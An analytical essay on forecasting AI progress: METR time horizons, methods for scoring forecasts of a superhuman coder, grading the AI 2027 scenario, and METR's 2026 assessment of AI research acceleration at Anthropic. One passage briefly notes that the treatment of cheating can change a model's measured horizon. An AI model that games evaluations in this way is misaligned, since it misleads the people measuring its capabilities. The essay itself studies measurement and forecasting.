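Some of the gap comes from timing the work differently, since OpenAI's researchers know their own code and the people METR times usually don't. At 50% reliability, a working week on METR's tests is about 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. Outsiders working on METR's own software took up to about 18 times as long as its maintainers, so familiarity with the code might explain nearly all of that gap. It is less likely to explain the gap at 80% reliability, which is a factor of 33.

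The tasks researchers give to agents are also changing. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing software to serve models to users. The same agents would succeed at 52% of their tasks overall if the two kinds were equally common, and at 68% if monitoring made up 80% of the tasks. Researchers who trust an agent more will probably give it harder and vaguer work, which would lower its success rate even as the agent improved. Median daily spending on coding agents rose from $1,500 to $2,400 per researcher between September and October, so researchers were evidently using them for more than before. Naam's data may therefore understate progress, but nobody can say by how much without a fixed sample of tasks.

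METR had already warned that an AI with a 50% horizon of a given length can't necessarily take over all shorter tasks, since some work isn't worth handing over below 98% reliability. Naam also acknowledges that *AI 2027* expected real work to be harder than METR's tests, but its allowance covers a fixed gap. A constant factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 20 months at four months per doubling, and Lifland's threshold already includes most of that. If the gap keeps growing, no fixed threshold will be high enough.

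The 80% figures seem more relevant for an AC. A company that has fired its engineers needs AI that rarely fails, and an agent that gets stuck on one in five short tasks would still need human help.

### Keeping a changing measure usable

Whoever revises a test should run old systems on the new version and publish both sets of results. Statisticians do something similar when they update the basket of goods in a price index. The systems should include weak, middling and strong ones, because a revision can change their scores by different factors. In METR's January table, GPT-5's horizon rose by a factor of 1.55. Applying that factor to the older result for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 gives 8.4 minutes, but its measured horizon on the new tasks was 3.5 minutes.

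METR could retest only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. Companies could help by keeping old models accessible to evaluators. Evaluators can also store every attempt, so that they can recalculate old scores after finding an error. Stored attempts made the March correction easy to apply, since it needed no new tests.

Evaluators should report each result with the range in which the test works. One possible rule is to report a horizon only if at least ten tasks are longer than it. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and 5 of about 16 hours, so under this rule its limit would have been between 8 and 16 hours. If the limit were 12 hours, the evaluator would report any longer horizon as "more than 12 hours", and a forecaster would treat that result as a lower bound instead of adding a point to the curve.

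The rule for retiring a proxy should exist before anyone knows the next result. Otherwise people will be tempted to find fault with a test when it disagrees with them, and overlook the same fault when it doesn't. A forecaster might decide to stop using a measure if any of these happens:

- The treatment of cheating changes a leading model's result by more than a factor of two.
- An audit finds that more than 5% of the test's problems reject correct answers.
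- More than a tenth of the people in a trial refuse or hold back tasks because they want to use AI.

The exact numbers are debatable, but GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, SWE-bench Verified and METR's second trial would each have failed by a wide margin.

After retiring a proxy, a forecaster can still project forward from its last good value, but the uncertainty has to grow with time. Suppose the last good value is Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026, and the doubling time is between three and six months. Nine months later, the best model's horizon should be between 34 and 96 hours. METR's November figure of about a working week falls near the bottom of that range, but it comes from a different set of tasks. A forecaster would want to know how Opus 4.6 does on the new tasks before joining that figure to the old curve.

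## Scoring a forecast before the milestone arrives

Nobody can yet fully score a forecast that the superhuman coder (SC) will arrive in 2028 or 2033, but people deciding whom to believe can look for partial evidence. It can come from the months that pass without an SC, from comparing events with a published scenario, and from forecasters' answers to related questions that resolve sooner. A few scoring methods need no outcome at all.

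### A year without a superhuman coder

In April 2025, Jurkovic's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder (SC) was 2028 (80% interval 2026 to 2040), and FutureSearch's was 2033 (2027 to beyond 2050). If 2026 ends without an SC, that will be slight evidence in favour of FutureSearch's forecast, because Jurkovic put more probability on an early arrival.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours one forecaster over another. It is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave it. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither. Lifland and Jurkovic published only whole years, so calculating the ratio requires some interpolation. Suppose each year stands for its midpoint, and the bottom of each interval is the forecaster's 10th percentile. Suppose also that the probability of an SC starts at zero in April 2025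 and rises linearly between these points.

Jurkovic's probability then reaches 10% in mid-2026 and 50% in mid-2028. The end of 2026 is a quarter of the way between those dates, so linear interpolation gives 20% by then. FutureSearch's probability by the same date is about 8%. The probability of no superhuman coder by the end of 2026 is thus about 92% for FutureSearch and 80% for Jurkovic, a ratio of about 1.15.

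| Date | Jurkovic's chance of an SC by then | FutureSearch's chance of an SC by then | Ratio favouring FutureSearch if there is no SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 20% | 8% | 1.15 |
| End of 2027 | 40% | 13% | 1.44 |
| End of 2030 | 58% | 33% | 1.60 |

A reader who starts out trusting both forecasts equally should give FutureSearch's forecast 54% of the weight and the other forecast 46% at the end of 2026. A year later, the split should be 59% to 41%.

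Other interpolations make little difference. Treating each year as its first day gives ratios of 1.29 for 2026 and 1.67 for 2027, and treating it as its last day gives 1.04 and 1.29. Smooth curves through the midpoints give 1.18 and 1.46. An SC arriving by the end of 2027 would be stronger evidence, because Jurkovic gave that outcome three times the probability FutureSearch did.

The Brier score can make an uneventful year look more informative than it is. If there is no SC by the end of 2027, Jurkovic's 40% gets a Brier score of 0.16 and FutureSearch's 13% gets 0.018, about a ninth of his. The difference between logarithmic scores measures the strength of the evidence directly. Those scores are 0.51 and 0.14, and the difference of 0.37 is the natural logarithm of 1.44, the ratio of the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to this outcome. SC is a single milestone, and reaching odds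 of 20 to 1 would take about eight independent milestones with that ratio.

Some people score forecasts by watching whose median moves. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) notes that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic all moved towards FutureSearch's later date during 2025. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier, and the post's author moved his own from 2032 to 2031. By this measure, FutureSearch was ahead until spring 2026 and then lost some of its lead.

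But a median can also move without any change of mind. Without the 20% that Jurkovic gave to an SC by the end of 2026, the median of his forecast is mid-2031 if interpolated with straight lines and late 2029 with a smooth curve. In January 2027, he could report a median one to three years later than his April 2025 one without having changed his mind. Revisions can also come long after the evidence for them. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, suspects that many of the forecasters who revised their dates in November 2026 should have done so months earlier.

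### Grading AI 2027's pace

*AI 2027* made dated predictions about the path to the SC, including revenue, computing power and benchmarks, and its authors have graded them more than once using a pace-of-progress multiplier. At 1x, events keep up with the scenario, and at 0.5x they take twice as long. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted valuations of $500 billion in June, but OpenAI didn't reach that figure until October. Growth predicted to take two months took six, a pace of about 0.33x.

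In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, the authors put the overall pace of the numerical predictions at about 65%. To convert a pace into a date, they divide the scenario's waiting time by it. The automated coder (AC) arrives 1.75 years after April 2025 in the scenario, so at a pace of 75% it would arrive 1.75 ÷ 0.75 = 2.33 years after, in about August 2027. The same sum gives these dates for the other figures they have published:

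| Grading | Pace | Implied date of the AC |
|---|---|---|
| February, lowest average across categories | 58% | April 2028 |
| February, headline figure | 65% | December 2027 |
| February, mean of individual predictions | 75% | August 2027 |
| February, median of individual predictions | 84% | May 2027 |
| August, bottom of the range | 70% | October 2027 |
| August, top of the range | 90% | March 2027 |

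All four February figures come from the same 15 predictions. Seven of these were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, so weighting every prediction equally gives a high figure. The authors preferred to average within each category first, because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. This choice is reasonable, but it can move the implied date by up to 11 months.

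Individual metrics differ even more. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on their original graph, which contained an error. The grade for time horizons therefore depends on which curve counts as the prediction.

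AI's effect on the speed of research was also behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of that effect at the start of the scenario. Their estimates for the end of 2025 were about the same as their original estimates for the scenario's start.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* bases its August range of 70% to 90% on a different list of predictions. The authors had dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, which would include the disappointing SWE-bench Verified score, and for late-2025 computing power. They also left out the computing budget of China's leading AI company for lack of data. Removing old predictions makes sense, since a benchmark score from mid-2025 is weak evidence of the pace a year later. But because the list changed, the rise from 65% to somewhere between 70% and 90% doesn't show that AI had sped up. The largest miss in August was public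 interest in AI, which the authors had measured with one survey question. They now wonder whether they should have picked a better measure.

A critic could give the scenario a much lower grade by using Naam's figures for OpenAI's own research tasks, and an admirer could give it a higher one by using revenue. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the scenario projected revenue of $38 billion a year for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

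Graders are also limited to the predictions the authors thought to make in April 2025. In February the authors pointed to benchmarks they considered among the most important for 2026. The scenario makes predictions about only one of them, time horizon, because the others didn't exist when the authors wrote it. Predictions without numbers don't affect the multiplier. For instance, the scenario's chapter on mid-2026 has China's government merging the country's AI projects, and the authors count this as a miss, but it doesn't change the multiplier.

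Even a perfect grade would leave the scenario's main claim untested. Two scenarios could have the same multiplier today and the same revenue, benchmark scores and time horizons until the end of 2026. AI could then start to speed up its own development in one, with the SC arriving within months, but get stuck on the last few per cent of coding work for years in the other. The authors seem aware of this, as they guessed in February that at the end of 2026 it would still be hard to be highly confident about whether AI would begin its rapid climb to superintelligence in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the AC forward by just one month because of the grading.

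### Questions that resolve sooner

Forecasters can get real scores on questions that resolve within a year or so. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. Besides RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, the questions included these:

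| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

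The forecasters predicted most benchmark results fairly well, but actual revenue was almost double their forecast, and they overestimated public concern by a factor of three.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from its models in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. Nobody could score the fourth forecast, about persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category.

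Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 generally predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The forecasters with longer timelines were slightly more accurate, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, so a year of results on these questions gave little reason to prefer either group's timelines.

One explanation is that people who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil. Erdil expects human-level AI to take decades, and a crucial difference between the two is how far they think benchmark scores measure progress towards it. High scores in 2025 would not have settled that disagreement.

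A question that resolves early helps to choose between two forecasters only if they give it different probabilities. If both give a 70% chance that AI will pass some score, the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever happens. If the first says 70% and the second says 20%, a "yes" favours the first by a factor of 3.5, and a "no" favours the second by a factor of about 2.7. Either result would be stronger evidence than 2026 and 2027 both passing without a superhuman coder (SC). Lifland and Erdil could look for questions about the point they disagree on, such as whether a leading AI company will let AI change most of its code without human review by the end of 2027.

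More recent results mostly show people underestimating AI. Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025 and has since compared its forecasts with events. Most panelists expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April. The panel's superforecasters, people with the best records on earlier questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. Todd forecast a best FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the actual best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

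Forecasts about mathematics were even further off. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't finished checking the proof. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

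Even a one-year forecast can be hard to score. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The trend since 2019 pointed to slightly under 20 hours, but she set her median higher in case recent progress was faster. Seven weeks later, after seeing METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought a horizon of over 100 hours was more likely, far above her original 80th percentile.

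She changed her mind because AI had got halfway to her median with ten months to go. No measurement had passed the median, and the margin of error on METR's estimate covered her whole range. She also doubted that METR could make enough new tasks to measure horizons for the rest of the year. The original tasks can't show whether 24 or 100 hours was closer to the true horizon, and METR's November result comes from different tasks, so her forecast may never get an exact score.

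### Whether short-range skill lasts

Using these results to judge forecasts of the SC assumes that people who forecast well one year ahead also forecast well ten years ahead. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives reasons to doubt this. People improve at short-range questions by making a forecast, seeing the result and trying again, which they can't do many times with ten-year questions. Short-range practice may also teach them habits that don't suit long-range questions. For example, "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice about next month but may be bad advice about the next decade.

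Many old forecasts are too vague to grade, which limits their use as evidence. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed long-range forecasts, adds that even precise ones can be impossible to check, for instance because nobody reliably measures the quantity any more. Forecasts of time horizons and coding uplift could easily become impossible to check for the same reason.

The best-known evidence comes from forecasts about world politics. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. The forecasts looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead and came from research that began in 1988. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports accuracy as an AUC, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to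 a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On 25-year questions about nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. The score was 0.86 on five-year questions about border changes, which were the easiest of the border questions.

These are impressive results for 25-year forecasts, but they don't carry over easily to AI. AUC depends only on ranking, so a forecaster who halved all her probabilities would keep the same score, but anyone choosing between 2028 and 2033 for the superhuman coder needs accurate probabilities. The questions were also about things that change slowly, and some may have been easy. A specialist in 1988 could list the few countries with a serious nuclear programme, but AI forecasters have no similar list of candidate technologies from which some superhuman coders have already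 emerged.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to connect short-range and long-run forecasts directly. In its 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters answered short-range questions and also estimated long-run threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have known outcomes, on subjects including AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 169 participants' results on those questions up to mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

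But the two groups disagreed about the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion didn't bring the groups much closer. Three years of results then gave no overall reason to prefer either group. Even if one group had clearly been more accurate, a better record on renewable energy would have been weak evidence that it was right about AI in 2100.

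Good forecasters' usual methods may also work badly for AI. They normally start with how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* observes that people and AI systems with excellent records on other subjects have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave about a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Perhaps reasoning from one big idea, such as the steady gains from more computing power, works better for AI than for other subjects.

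Some experts are not puzzled by the long list of missed forecasts since 2022. Events with a 5% chance should happen 5% of the time, and AI abilities tend to rise together, so the misses might amount to one mistake. By the same argument, people who expected fast progress and got ten benchmarks right may have made only one good guess. Their record is still some reason to take an early SC seriously, but a much weaker one than ten independent successes would be.

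Researchers may eventually be able to test long-range forecasting without waiting. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment in which researchers train an AI without any knowledge of modern events and ask it to forecast what came next. An AI that had read nothing written after 1990 could forecast 2015, and researchers could grade it the same day. They would have to be very careful to keep later information out of the training data. Even then, the experiment would mainly show which methods had worked for past technologies.

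### Scoring forecasters against one another

Some methods score people against other people's answers instead of outcomes. In reciprocal scoring, each forecaster or team tries to predict another's forecast. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, each team's best way to match them is to give the most accurate answer it can. Reciprocal scoring also works for questions that no outcome could settle, such as what would have happened under a different policy.

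*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested this on questions that did have outcomes. It randomly assigned some people to be scored on other people's forecasts and others on the outcomes, using a proper scoring rule. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. This shows that people can forecast accurately without being scored on outcomes, at least on questions that resolve. It doesn't show that the same incentive would keep them accurate about the SC, where the whole group could be wrong for years without finding out.

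Suppose two teams are forecasting whether an SC will exist by the end of 2030. Each starts with $100 and loses $1 for every percentage point between its forecast and the other team's. If the evidence supports 30%, both teams keep their $100 by reporting 30%, but they also keep it if both report 5%. A team that honestly reports 30% while expecting the other to report 5% expects to lose $25.

This could easily happen without any cheating. If organisers had used reciprocal scoring in the December 2024 survey, a researcher who expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem in 2026 would have done best to answer about 2054, like everyone else. Answering 2026 would have earned one of the worst scores, even if that answer turns out to be right.

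Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays people to report private observations honestly. Suppose two evaluators, Ann and Ben, each privately test an AI that has a 50% chance of being an SC. An SC passes each test 80% of the time, and any other AI passes 20%. If Ann sees a pass, the chance that the AI is an SC rises to 80%, so Ben's chance of also seeing a pass is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If Ann sees a failure, Ben's chance of seeing a pass is 32%.

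The organiser converts Ann's report into a forecast of Ben's report, 68% for a pass or 32% for a failure, and gives her its Brier score (lower is better):

| What happens | Ann's expected score |
|---|---|
| Ann sees a pass and reports it, and Ben is honest | 0.22 |
| Ann sees a pass but reports a failure, and Ben is honest | 0.35 |
| Both always report a pass, whatever they see | 0.10 |

If Ben is honest, Ann does best by being honest too. The two of them do better still, though, by always reporting a pass, which gives the organiser no information about the AI. Later versions of peer prediction make this kind of collusion less profitable, often by asking about many similar items and rewarding people only for agreeing more than chance would explain. But there are not many SCs to ask about. The organiser in this example also had to know how often an SC would pass the test, which nobody can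 measure before an SC exists.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know such probabilities. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. They score the logarithm of their answer's actual share divided by its average predicted share, so they do well if their answer is more common than the group expected. They also receive a smaller reward for predicting the shares accurately. Suppose 40% of a group say that an SC will exist by the end of 2030, but everyone predicted that 25% would. Before the reward for predictions, people who said "yes" score ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47, and those who said "no" score ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −0.22.

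This encourages honesty because people usually treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Someone who believes "yes" therefore expects more people to say "yes" than someone who believes "no" does, and she expects the group to underestimate how many will. The method can also reveal knowledge that only a minority has. Many people wrongly say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered, so "no" is more common than the group predicted.

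Nobody knows the date of the SC the way some people know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. At best, the Bayesian truth serum could reveal what engineers have learned from their companies' unreleased models. If they have all drawn the same wrong conclusion from those models, the method will still reward them for reporting that conclusion honestly.

Self-resolving prediction markets score forecasts against a later forecast instead of the outcome. In a design that Siddarth Srinivasan and colleagues proposed in 2023, traders state their probabilities one after another, and the market has a small chance of closing after each trade. Most traders earn more the closer they were to the final probability. The last trader has seen everyone else's forecasts, so the final probability should reflect the most information. This assumption is reasonable when traders bring new evidence. If they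 all rely on the same chart of time horizons, the last trader knows little more than the first, and early traders can profit by guessing how later ones will read the chart.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose using measures like these to supplement scores on real outcomes. For the SC, an organiser could pay half of the prize now for predicting other forecasters' answers and half in 2031 for predicting the outcome. If two teams believed the probability was 30% but agreed to report 5%, each would expect a Brier score in 2031 that was 0.06 worse than if it had reported 30%. That penalty is small, and forecasters who expect an SC to make money less useful by 2031 may not care about it.

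## Deciding whether the milestone has arrived

An organiser who promises forecasters half their prize in 2031 will need someone to decide what the outcome was. This could be hard even if the superhuman coder (SC) exists by then, because it will probably appear first inside a company, after a series of models that each did slightly more of the work, while the company is also hiring people and buying computers. Nobody has had to rule on an SC yet, but in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and METR each ruled on a related threshold. METR used Anthropic's data but gave what sounded like the opposite answer to Anthropic's.

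### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The company has tested for this by asking whether AI has doubled the pace of its work. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff studied the company from the inside to see whether progress had sped up, how much of the speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop the speed-up. They published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

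According to the summary of METR's access that Zvi quotes, Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and records of which employees were responsible for which advances. METR also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted it.

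METR's headline estimate of a doubling compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and applies only to well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa explains, METR also varied its assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed. The estimate then ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most versions fit the data about equally well. The assumption matters because index points have no natural unit. If METR assumes the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty, the newest models gain more points for the same results.

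*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, in which case part of its later speed-up was catching up. A forecaster interested in the leading company should give this lower figure some weight.

The 80% share that METR attributed to AI is even less certain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR gave very little weight to the 12-fold productivity gain that staff reported.

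### Anthropic's own verdicts

In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that the company's argument about automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR considered a staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample and its wording, and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

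In another risk report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

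Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document it published with the model in September, found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. According to Zvi, the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, put the speed-up at 1.7x.

| Verdict | Estimated speed-up | Has the pace doubled? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report, public version | Below 2x | Not yet |
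| Anthropic's August report, private version | Just below 2x | Plausibly |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5x | Not in a sustained way because of AI |
| METR, November | About 2x | Roughly, with AI causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration |

The figures differ partly because they cover different models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its 1.9x is higher than the Haiku card's 1.7x because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that three of these models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October, respectively. The last may not have been finished when Anthropic published the Opus card.

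Most of the remaining difference arises because METR's doubling includes every cause of faster progress, while the Opus card covers only AI's contribution. METR's central estimates are that progress is 1.9 times as fast and that AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9. That puts AI's contribution at 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72x, slightly short of a doubling and compatible with the Opus card. Lifland and colleagues also derive 1.7x from METR's figures. For AI alone to double the pace at an 80% share, overall progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast, which is well within the range METR considered plausible.

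Someone could reasonably decide either way on this evidence. Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the policy at Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the statement that ETV Bharat printed, he promised a report within weeks on where the company stood, but didn't say whether it had crossed the threshold.

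### Faster than before, or faster than without AI

"Twice as fast" also needs a baseline. METR compared Anthropic's progress with Anthropic's own past progress. In August, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). These comparisons give different answers if AI was already helping during the earlier period. Suppose AI made Anthropic's research 1.15 times as fast on average between March 2024 and October 2025. A further 1.7x since then would make research 1.7 × 1.15 = 1.96 times as fast as without AI, which is too close to 2 to tell whether research had doubled in speed.

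The March 2025 version of Anthropic's policy used another baseline. It counted acceleration as dramatic if one year brought as much progress as two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective computing power grew about 35-fold in an average year of that period, so the threshold was about 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in one year. A company whose progress in 2025 had been slower than this average could double its pace and still fall short. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so anyone judging whether the threshold has been met has to say which version they are using.

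### Separating AI from staff and computing power

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the acceleration. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to buy more computing power, since otherwise their ideas will have to wait to be tested.

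Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, whether human or AI, and C is the computing power available for research. Suppose both are twice what they would have been on their old trends. The extra labour multiplies the speed by 2^0.55 = 1.46 and the extra computing power multiplies it by 2^0.45 = 1.37, so progress is twice as fast. If AI did all the extra labour, it accounts for 55% of the acceleration, measured in logarithms. Its share is lower if new employees did some of that labour. Tadepalli estimates that the share at Anthropic is under 50%, compared with METR's estimate of 80%.

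Whether he or METR is closer depends partly on how much of the speedup is attributed to AI. If Anthropic lost its AI tomorrow but kept the computers, progress in this example would fall from 2x to 1.37x, so AI gets credit for a factor of 1.46. But if the company bought the computers only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI is indirectly responsible for the whole doubling. Both answers are sensible. A regulator could use the factor of 1.46 to estimate what would happen if companies stopped using AI in research, while a historian explaining why progress sped up could credit AI with the whole doubling.

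An evaluator can at least measure the inputs. Monthly records of research staff and research computing power, going back two or three years, would show how much faster each had grown than before. Under the same formula, having 50% more researchers than the old hiring trend implied would make progress about 1.25 times as fast. METR thought other causes had been important in late 2025 and that AI had become the main one by October 2026. This is easier to check if the records show when hiring surged and when staff began using each model.

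None of this is necessary if the evaluator can test the AI directly. An SC is defined by what AI agents can do, so a company could have one and still progress slowly overall because it lacks computing power. A company could also double its pace with good assistants without having an SC. METR's staff heard that most of the acceleration came from AI helping people, with some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. They assessed acceleration, so even with 11 weeks of access they did not directly determine whether Anthropic had an automated coder (AC).

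### OpenAI's research intern and its High rating

OpenAI has judged for itself whether it reached a milestone it had set. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. That month, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had one. It meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it and setting the priorities.

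The claim may still be true, but OpenAI's other figures show that this depends heavily on the success rate required. Extrapolating its agents' October success rates from tasks of a few hours to tasks of three working days gives a rate of about 17%, which would impress few employers in an intern. However, researchers' everyday requests are often vague, and the claim covers only well-defined tasks. An outsider would want to see the tasks, the success rate that OpenAI required, and how often a person had to step in.

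In November OpenAI reportedly classified a model as High in AI self-improvement. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, defined High in April 2025 as having the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. If that doubles research labour, Greenblatt's formula implies progress about 1.46 times as fast. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's definition of High without meeting Anthropic's test for a doubling in the speed of progress. OpenAI's next level, Critical, requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months.

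A High rating doesn't always mean that a model has reached the threshold, either. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. This is sensible for deciding on safeguards, but a judge who counted every precautionary rating as an arrival would record milestones too early. The judge therefore needs to know whether the November rating was precautionary.

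### Who should rule, and with what access

A company knows the most about its own AI, but it has reasons both to understate and to overstate its progress. Admitting that a model has crossed a threshold can lead to extra safeguards and unwelcome attention. Claiming rapid progress can attract investors, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public within weeks of METR's report. Because the bias could go either way, an outsider can't correct the company's verdict by always adjusting it in the same direction.

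An outside evaluator is a better choice, though not a fully independent one. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. A company that disliked a verdict could cooperate less next time. Forecasters can reduce this risk by naming two evaluators in advance.

To decide whether an SC has arrived, an evaluator needs more access than METR had in the autumn. Reading records and interviewing staff may be enough to estimate how fast a company is moving, but testing what an AI can do requires running it on tasks the evaluator has chosen, with the company's own code. A separate agreement of 15 October comes closer to providing that access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and tools much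 like those of Anthropic's own risk staff. They may publish without approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

The right to publish matters as much as access. In the 11-week investigation, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on that material. An evaluator should insist on at least these terms, and on publishing the verdict, its probability and the estimated date of arrival without redactions. A second evaluator could then read the full evidence and state whether it supports the verdict. Zvi favours the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

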